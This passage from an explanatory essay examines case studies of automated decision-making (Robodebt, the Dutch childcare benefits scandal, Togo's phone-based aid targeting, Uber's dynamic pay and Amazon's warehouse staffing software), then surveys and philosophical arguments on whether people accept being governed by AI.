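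Many people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in use for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions and that the benefits agency bring them to senior officials' attention.

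The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero the debts based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The prime minister apologised in June 2020. In 2023 the Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

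Robodebt contained no AI, and a lack of intelligence was not its main problem. Any welfare officer, and probably any recent language model, could have explained why a yearly total is a poor guide to someone's income in one fortnight. The Commissioner was struck by how little interest officials took in whether the scheme was lawful. The scheme was meant to recover money, and a false debt counted as a success if someone paid it. The evidence also showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary of the Commissioner's report by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT.

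### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of the model's risk indicators was unlawful discrimination. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed a flagged application were not told why the model had flagged it.

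The model selected people for scrutiny, but a rule made by humans caused most of the financial damage. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year, the allowance covered €10,000, and she could document only €1,900 of her €2,000 share, the tax authority could demand all €10,000 back. A proportionate rule might reclaim about €100. If the authority suspected fraud, it could also refuse to let her pay in instalments.

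When fraud teams suspected a childcare agency, they sometimes stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, so software did not select all the victims. The Netherlands has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had lost their savings or homes.

Appeals failed for years because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. Human review does not guarantee mercy, since the judges could read the law and hear from the parents and still enforced the rule.

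### Emergency aid in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send cash to people who had lost their income in the pandemic. It had no register of poor households, and officials could not safely go door to door to create one. The American charity GiveDirectly funded the rural part of the programme, for which researchers used satellite images and survey data to find the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts. They then asked several thousand phone users about their living standards and used the answers to train a model to estimate poverty from phone records, such as patterns of calls and mobile data use. People applied by phone, and those the model estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day received monthly payments on their phones.

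Emily Aiken and her colleagues evaluated the method in *Nature* in 2022. Their main measure was the exclusion error, the share of poor people whom a method wrongly leaves out. The phone model made 4 to 21 percent fewer such errors than the geographic options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. But it made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have required a complete national register of households. If the phone model missed 450 out of every 1,000 poor people, an invented figure, these percentages would mean:

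| Method | Poor people missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Choosing whole districts | 469 to 570 |
| Phone records | 450 |
| Complete register, which Togo did not have | 333 to 413 |

The model therefore looks good or bad depending on what it is compared with. For a government that needed to pay people within weeks, the fair comparison was with choosing which districts to pay. A government with several years to prepare would do better to build the register.

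Some of the people who designed the method also evaluated it, although they published comparisons that went against it. The method could not reach anyone without access to a phone. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejected would have had trouble contesting the decision, because no single piece of evidence, like Mia's payslips, could disprove a judgment based on her pattern of calls. The model also used records from before people knew their calls could earn them money. If Togo used it every year, some people would learn to change their phone use to look poor, much as Rosa could gain by hiding her coins.

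### Uber's pay algorithm

A company that sets pay by algorithm also decides how much of the customer's money to keep. Until 2023, British Uber drivers earned a fare based mainly on time and distance, and Uber kept 25 percent of it. Uber then switched to dynamic pricing, in which it calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It has not disclosed all the factors it uses.

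Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used their rights under data protection law to obtain their records from Uber. They compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusting for inflation but not for the drivers' own costs:

| Average pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
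| Per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the loss came from waiting. Judging from the figures, drivers were busy about 60 percent of the time before the change and 53 percent after it. Extra drivers on the road would have increased waiting even under the old formula, and Uber can add drivers at little cost because it doesn't pay them to wait. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) treats the algorithm as the direct cause, which this evidence doesn't establish.

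The study's findings on Uber's share are also easy to misread. University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) says that Uber's commission rose from around 25 percent to 29 percent. That is the median, and the mean stayed at 25 percent, as Uber had claimed. But an unchanged mean can hide a larger share of the money, because Uber now takes a higher percentage of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30:

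| | Uber's share of the £10 fare | Uber's share of the £30 fare | Mean percentage | Uber receives | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commission | 25% | 25% | 25% | £10 | £30 |
| Variable commission | 10% | 40% | 25% | £13 | £27 |

Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber keeps for each hour a driver is busy rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70, between early 2020 and late 2024. Some of this rise may be due to inflation, because they mention adjusting hourly pay for inflation but don't mention adjusting this figure.

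Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Earlier experience also became much less useful. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so pay had not become random. Drivers might eventually learn the new patterns, but they have far less information than the model, which used more than 60 facts about each trip.

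The sample is small compared with Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. It comes from people who signed up with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for drivers, and those whose pay had fallen may have been keener to join.

Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said that British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers work or each works longer, so the higher total does not answer the main finding. A weekly total also doesn't show drivers on which trips Uber took half the fare.

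In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers. The group claims that Uber uses each driver's history to predict the lowest pay they will accept, according to 24 Chasa's *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* reports that one London driver said he was offered £23 for a job for which a colleague was offered £27. He blames his record of accepting low-paid trips. Uber attributes such gaps to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing, and says that pay depends on the trip rather than the driver's behaviour.

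That seems to conflict with what Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024. Binns and colleagues quote him describing using drivers' behaviour to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He may have meant only that Uber chooses which driver sees which trip. The audit doesn't settle the question either. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers, but their pay may have held up because they spent less time waiting. An outside expert could test the claim by having Uber's system price the same trip, at the same moment, for drivers with different histories.

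If the accusation is true, a more accurate algorithm would make drivers poorer. A crude system has to offer both drivers £27, so the one who would have accepted £23 gets an extra £4. An accurate system would offer that driver £23, and Uber would keep the £4.

Uber drivers can refuse an offer they think is too low, but they have had to go to court to find out how Uber calculated it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data to set pay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information. Regulators can act on a larger scale, but slowly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million because Uber's software had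 shut drivers out of their accounts without human review between 2018 and 2022, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber says it will appeal.

### Amazon's warehouse trial

Amazon has tested software that divides work rather than pay. The system, Full Facility Load Balancing, compares package volumes with staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving people to busier parts of the warehouse. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon calls these numbers inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models.

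Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the system off. They complained that it reacted to brief lulls, took people from critical areas and left some workers idle while different programs synchronised. If eight packers face a six-minute lull, for example, keeping them where they are wastes 48 minutes of work, while sending them to another area and back, at five minutes each way, wastes 80.

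Managers also objected that the software did not take account of who the workers were. In El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, one asked whether it understood that a man who was 1.90 metres tall and weighed 113 kilos was better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45. The example is crude, and a manager who assigns work by age and build may break discrimination law. But supervisors know things about their staff that package counts leave out, which is the problem Mona had with the missing stove.

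In one document, Amazon argues that without mandatory rules, manual overrides and old habits undermine even the best algorithms, as Newmoney's *Amazon* reports. Its planning documents set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). But soon after the pilot began at one site, a manager asked for the system to be switched off, and within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

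Amazon says the premise of these reports is wrong. It says that it is testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still make the final decisions, and that the criticisms come from an early stage of the trial. The last point fits what happened with a similar program, AutoFlow. In 2019 it sent people back and forth after small changes in demand, but BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon flagship fulfillment center where machines run the show* reports that it improved with time.

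BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers using loopholes to add staff hours when they feared for their own area's productivity. A manager who keeps two spare packers may know that a truck is about to arrive, or may be hoarding staff, like the departments that exaggerated the value of a new machine. Amazon is right that it can't measure the software's accuracy if managers keep overruling it, but it doesn't need to enforce the recommendations permanently. It could enforce them on randomly chosen shifts and record each manager's reason for objecting on the others.

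### What separated the failures from the success

| System | Data | Objective | Appeal | What humans did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yearly income treated as fortnightly income | Recover overpayments | Tribunal rulings helped individuals but left the formula alone | Designed the error and ignored people who caught it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Weak signs of fraud, including nationality | Find errors and fraud | Courts upheld the strict rule until 2019 | Made the penalties severe, then took years to expose them |
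| Aid in Togo | Phone records checked against a survey | Reach the poorest | Hard to contest a score | Measured the errors and published them |
| Uber's pay | Detailed trip records that drivers mostly cannot see | Not fully disclosed | Lawsuits and complaints to regulators | Drivers pooled their records to audit the system |
| Amazon's staffing | Package volumes, with little about individual workers | Use fewer working hours | Managers could override | Caught some errors and may have caused others |

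Togo had some of the weakest data in the table, because calling patterns indicate poverty much less reliably than Australian tax records indicate annual income. But the researchers compared the model's guesses with what people said about their lives, so they knew roughly how often it was wrong. If Australian officials had collected full payslips for a few hundred people before sending any letters, they would have found cases like Mia's almost immediately.

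The programmes also differed in the harm an error caused. Togo was giving money away, so a person the model missed was no poorer than before, though she may have gone hungry. The Australian and Dutch systems took money from people who had often already spent it. Accusing someone of owing money may therefore require a much more accurate method than handing out emergency cash does.

Most of the blame for the two welfare disasters belongs to the governments that ran the systems. They chose what to look for, put the burden of proof on the public and kept going after warnings. But Amsterdam's experience suggests that automation may not be safe even when a government is careful. With the Dutch scandal in mind, the city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It left out nationality and gender, consulted welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and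 adjusted it when it wrongly flagged too many migrants. The city abandoned the model after a live pilot. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw found that in the pilot the model had instead wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women, and had done no better than caseworkers.

Smart Check's failure left nobody with a false debt, because Amsterdam had defined success in advance and was willing to stop the pilot. But the pilot shows that a carefully designed model can still fail.

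Automation made some of the harm worse because a national formula, like a hiring algorithm that many firms share, makes the same mistake in every file. These cases are stronger evidence against careless automation than against advanced AI, since a capable language model could have been used to phone Mia's employer and check when she worked there. That would have depended on the model's instructions, and a government that wanted to collect the debts might not have paid for the call.

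The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their algorithms and business rules so that independent experts can examine them. Services Australia says the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Uber's drivers cannot examine the rules that set their pay. The records Uber supplied had no trip ID numbers, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to journeys by their times to work out Uber's cut of each trip.

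## Whether people accept being governed by AI

Nobody asked the Australian students or the British Uber drivers whether they wanted an algorithm to calculate their income. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people choose between an algorithm and a human in an experiment with real money. Most chose the algorithm, but they then rated its decisions slightly lower than a human's.

### Choosing who divides the money

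The 192 players, nearly all students, took part online through the University of Hamburg. Each first earned tokens in three tasks: a coin toss (luck), counting zeros against the clock (effort), and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). In pairs, they then saw what both had earned, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute it. If they disagreed, the software picked one player's choice at random. Each player did this six times, with different partners.

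The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat €10 and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated 506 people in Britain and Germany who had earlier said how they would divide such earnings. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, about 76 percent of these people left the earnings unchanged and 22 percent split them equally, so the algorithm chose each option with the same probability as its share of the answers. Players knew that the algorithm used a survey of several hundred people, but not how.

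Players chose the algorithm 63 percent of the time. In a second version, Chugunova and Luhan gave the human a possible reason to favour one player. Everyone had picked one of two paintings at the start, and players now saw whether the human shared their taste or their partner's. In other experiments, people have favoured their own group even when the groups were this trivial. The algorithm's share rose only to 64 percent, and it was much the same whether players could expect to gain or lose from favouritism. Fear of bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference, though people might worry more about bias from stronger ties, such as a boss promoting his nephew.

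Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. If they hoped this would help them keep their earnings, they were mistaken, because the human deciders divided the tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

### Why they liked the results less

Players later rated each decision's fairness and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. Adjusted for the outcome, ratings of human decisions were about a quarter of a point higher than those of AI decisions on both measures. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to players' ratings.

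Consistency mattered much more. Someone who thinks everyone should end up equal would split all the tokens, while someone who thinks people deserve what they work for might split only the winnings from the coin toss. Players tolerated either principle, even if it was not their own. But splitting the pay for counting while leaving the coin-toss winnings alone fits no familiar idea of fairness, and players rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm made them. The algorithm made inconsistent decisions 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the humans, because it drew its decision on each task separately. That would lower its average fairness rating by roughly another 0.14 points. A programmer could fix this by making it apply one principle to all three tasks.

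The quarter-point gap in fairness ratings is less certain than the finding that players chose the algorithm. In a second analysis, which added players who had no say in who decided, the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Each session also had only two human deciders.

It is also unclear whether the players preferred the algorithm itself or the survey behind it. The algorithm used the views of 506 disinterested people, while the alternative was one stranger. Some players might have been just as happy with a printed table of the survey results. Chugunova and Luhan found that players who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which is some evidence against this explanation. But an AI that sets bonuses to raise profits would not be using the views of disinterested people.

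### Chatbots and politicians

Surveys can cover much larger stakes than a few euros, but their results depend heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group that campaigns for public influence over AI, runs an international survey called Global Dialogues. About 1,050 people in 68 countries took part in the fourth round, held in 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so.

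The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* concludes from this that 58 percent trust chatbots more than their representatives. The two figures don't show that, because if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30 percent trusted their chatbot but not officials. Chatbots have also had fewer chances to disappoint people, since they have never made decisions like raising taxes or closing a hospital. Only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make AI, which may be the more relevant figure if those companies would control an AI that governed.

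About 38 percent of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants, 36.6 percent agreed. But when the group asked the same people how they would most like their community to make decisions, just 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them. Nearly half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. Only 8.4 percent wanted a human to decide for them, which suggests that many participants dislike being governed by anyone. The participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, and the group says the survey is not a nationally representative poll.

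IE University, a private university in Spain, pays for a regular survey of Europeans. In January 2019 it polled 2,500 adults in seven countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later the university published *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, but the survey question was milder than that title. Researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI, according to NBC Washington. In Europe 51 percent were in favour, though some of them may mainly have wanted fewer politicians. In Britain 31 percent were in favour. Because the questions differed, the two surveys can't show whether support had doubled.

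### What 94 percent of chief executives said

In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), 94 percent of chief executives said that an AI agent's business advice could be "equal or better" than a human director's. This figure includes any executives who thought AI only as good as a director, so it does not show that 94 percent rated AI's advice above that of at least one board member. Dataiku's blog post *Confessions From 500 Global CEOs* omits the words "equal or".

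The Harris Poll surveyed 504 chief executives of large companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in early 2025. Dataiku, which sells software for building AI agents, paid for the poll. The chief executives also had an interest, since directors can dismiss them and an AI adviser cannot. They rated AI's advice and did not have to give it a vote.

Chief executives were more cautious in a follow-up poll in early 2026. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that 34 percent of 900 chief executives would not let AI make decisions without human approval. Confidence in using AI agents on a large scale fell from 41 to 31 percent in a year. The second poll added four countries in Asia and the Middle East, so part of the fall may come from asking different people.

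### Working for an AI

Employees are much less keen on an AI boss than chief executives are on an AI adviser. The table compares results from IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), a Quinnipiac University poll covered in ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026), and a survey by the software company Workday covered in Allwork.Space's *AI Can Work With Us But Can't Be The Boss Of Us* (2025).

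| Poll | Question | People asked | Sponsor | In favour of an AI boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, October 2025 | Which would you rather have, a human boss who makes occasional mistakes or a flawless AI boss? | 3,010 adults in ten European countries | The university | 9.7% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Would you take a job where an AI program was your direct supervisor and set your tasks and schedule? | 1,397 American adults | The university | 15% |
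| Workday, August 2025 | Are you comfortable with AI managing you? | Employees in several countries | Workday, which sells software for managing staff | 30% |

The table paraphrases the survey questions. Part of the spread in results probably comes from the original wording, since people can be comfortable with an arrangement they would not choose. Headlines are a poor guide to these surveys. HRreview's *Move over, human bosses* says most staff want AI in charge, but in the survey it describes, 62 percent preferred a human manager and 34 percent an AI.

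Some of the nine in ten people who would turn down a flawless AI boss may not have believed it would be flawless. The question also doesn't specify what the AI would be flawless at, and a boss who never makes a mistake in pursuing the owners' profit could be miserable to work for. The Hamburg students also risked only a few euros on a single division, while a boss can affect someone's life for years. This difference in stakes may explain most of the gap between the 63 percent of students who chose an algorithm and the 10 percent of people who would choose an AI boss.

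### What changes people's minds

People are more willing to let AI apply rules than make them. In IE University's 2024 survey, 79 percent supported AI for public services such as managing traffic, but people opposed using it for parole decisions, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. In 2021, a third of Europeans preferred to have an algorithm rather than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or a work visa. When the Collective Intelligence Project told participants to assume that AI made more accurate decisions than people, 71 percent still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 66 percent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Amodei's modest proposal, in which AI helps people claim benefits that a legislature has set, would therefore probably meet less resistance than his radical one.

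For more routine decisions, acceptance depends partly on practical advantages. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey in which people chose an algorithm over a human 52.2 percent of the time. The algorithm's cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices, but its access to sensitive data made no meaningful difference.

Visible errors can undo this advantage. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. Managers of company data seem to feel the same way. Dataiku reports that 74 percent of them would go back to human-run processes if AI got more than 6 percent of its answers wrong. That would be a mistake if people made more errors than the AI. For example, if staff get 100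 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and the AI gets 70 wrong, going back to the staff adds 30 errors. Chugunova and Luhan found no such double standard, perhaps because their players were subject to a decision instead of choosing which tool to use.

The same managers value explanations, at least in principle. Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025) reports that 80 percent consider an accurate decision riskier than a wrong one if only the wrong one can be explained. But only 19 percent always require AI agents to show their work before approving it.

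There is less evidence on whether a right of appeal makes people more accepting. The consultancy BCG, which advises governments, says that public reporting, independent audits and the chance to appeal to a human all raise trust. In the closest experiment, a later one by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. If a little control is enough to reassure people, a company could win their acceptance with an appeal process that changes almost nothing, like Uber's largely symbolic reviews, which an Amsterdam court criticised.

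Distrust of present leaders is the most popular explanation for support for AI in politics. According to TechCentral, Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University centre behind the 2019 survey, linked its result to growing mistrust of politicians. Such mistrust could explain why many people think an AI would decide better, but it doesn't give them a reason to want an AI in sole charge. In the ninth Global Dialogues round, nearly half of respondents said one of the main barriers to taking part in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. They would have the same complaint about an AI that nobody could influence.

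### Good decisions that people cannot contest

Surveys can show whether people accept a decision-maker, but not whether it has a right to decide. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that algorithms may lack that right even when they decide well. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public decisions bind people who never agreed to them, so a government owes those people a justification.
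2. A good outcome is only part of that justification. People must also be able to follow how the government reached its decision and take part in the process.
3. Algorithms often do better than officials by using patterns that people cannot follow.
4. The better algorithms become, the stronger the case for using them, and the less people can understand or contest what the government does to them.

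Danaher modelled his objection to rule by algorithm on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but she has no right to lock the patient's fridge. Danaher considers both resisting algorithms that people can't follow and finding ways to live with them, and is pessimistic about both. Resisting them means giving up their better decisions, and a human reviewer is little help if she can't follow the algorithm either.

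The argument sets too high a standard if it requires everyone to understand every decision. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Understanding is also not enough, since anyone could follow the Robodebt formula and it still produced false debts. A more convincing requirement is that people be able to contest a decision. This is a stronger objection to Togo's phone scores than to a formula whose result Mia could disprove with her payslips. Today's language models can at least produce reasons in plain words, which most algorithms could not do in 2016. Those reasons are useful only if they determined the decision, or if someone else can check whether they justify it.

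Other philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, think a form of government is justified by its results. Suppose a city's housing board finds homes for 800 families a year, and an AI that nobody understands would find homes for 1,000 with the same money. Anyone who keeps the board for its procedures would find it hard to tell the other 200 families that their homes matter less than a public hearing. This is a serious challenge to Danaher.

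But the city would have to know that the results were better. The AI might count a family as housed after sending them to a single room two hours from their jobs, and the city would probably learn this from complaints. So even someone who cares only about results has a good reason to want appeals. The city would also have to agree on what counts as a better result, and Ana, Ben and Carl could not agree on that even when they had all the numbers.

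### Authority that people can take back

Estlund's objection is much weaker if people choose the AI themselves. Shareholders already let directors make decisions they will never see, and parliaments let central banks set interest rates. Shareholders or voters could appoint an AI for a fixed term and keep the right to dismiss it. Its authority would then come from the people who appointed it, as a chief executive's does, rather than from being cleverer than they are.

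This is the best answer to Danaher, but people must be able to use their right to dismiss the AI. Voters would need information that the AI had not selected and someone able to take over. A company that had let its last experienced managers go ten years earlier might be unable to dismiss its AI, even if its shareholders wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss of control across whole societies.

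A vote also does little for a person the AI has treated unfairly. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, an AI wrongly bills one resident €1,000 and saves each of the others €50. The other 99 have a reason to keep the AI and can outvote the resident it billed, so she needs an appeal that can cancel the bill.

In a company, the shareholders vote, so their approval of an AI would not give it any authority from the 400 workers whose plant it closed. Workers have no say in choosing a human chief executive either, except in countries such as Germany, where employees elect some directors. Their objection therefore applies to companies in general, whether a person or an AI runs them.

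### Why popularity does not settle the matter

Majorities can support a system for reasons that have little to do with its right to govern. In DeepMind's sharing game, most players voted for a rule over human referees without knowing that an AI had designed the rule. The people who support a system may also not be the ones it harms. Robodebt would still have charged Mia a debt she didn't owe even if most Australians had supported it.

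Public opposition alone doesn't settle the question either. Courts sometimes have to protect people whom the majority dislikes, and a public that rejected the housing AI out of habit would be harming 200 families. But if the government ignored the objections, people might hide information from the system, sue or refuse to cooperate, and the AI might then house fewer families than forecast. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), the law article behind the Brookings survey, argues that policy has to take people's preferences into account whether regulators follow or override them.
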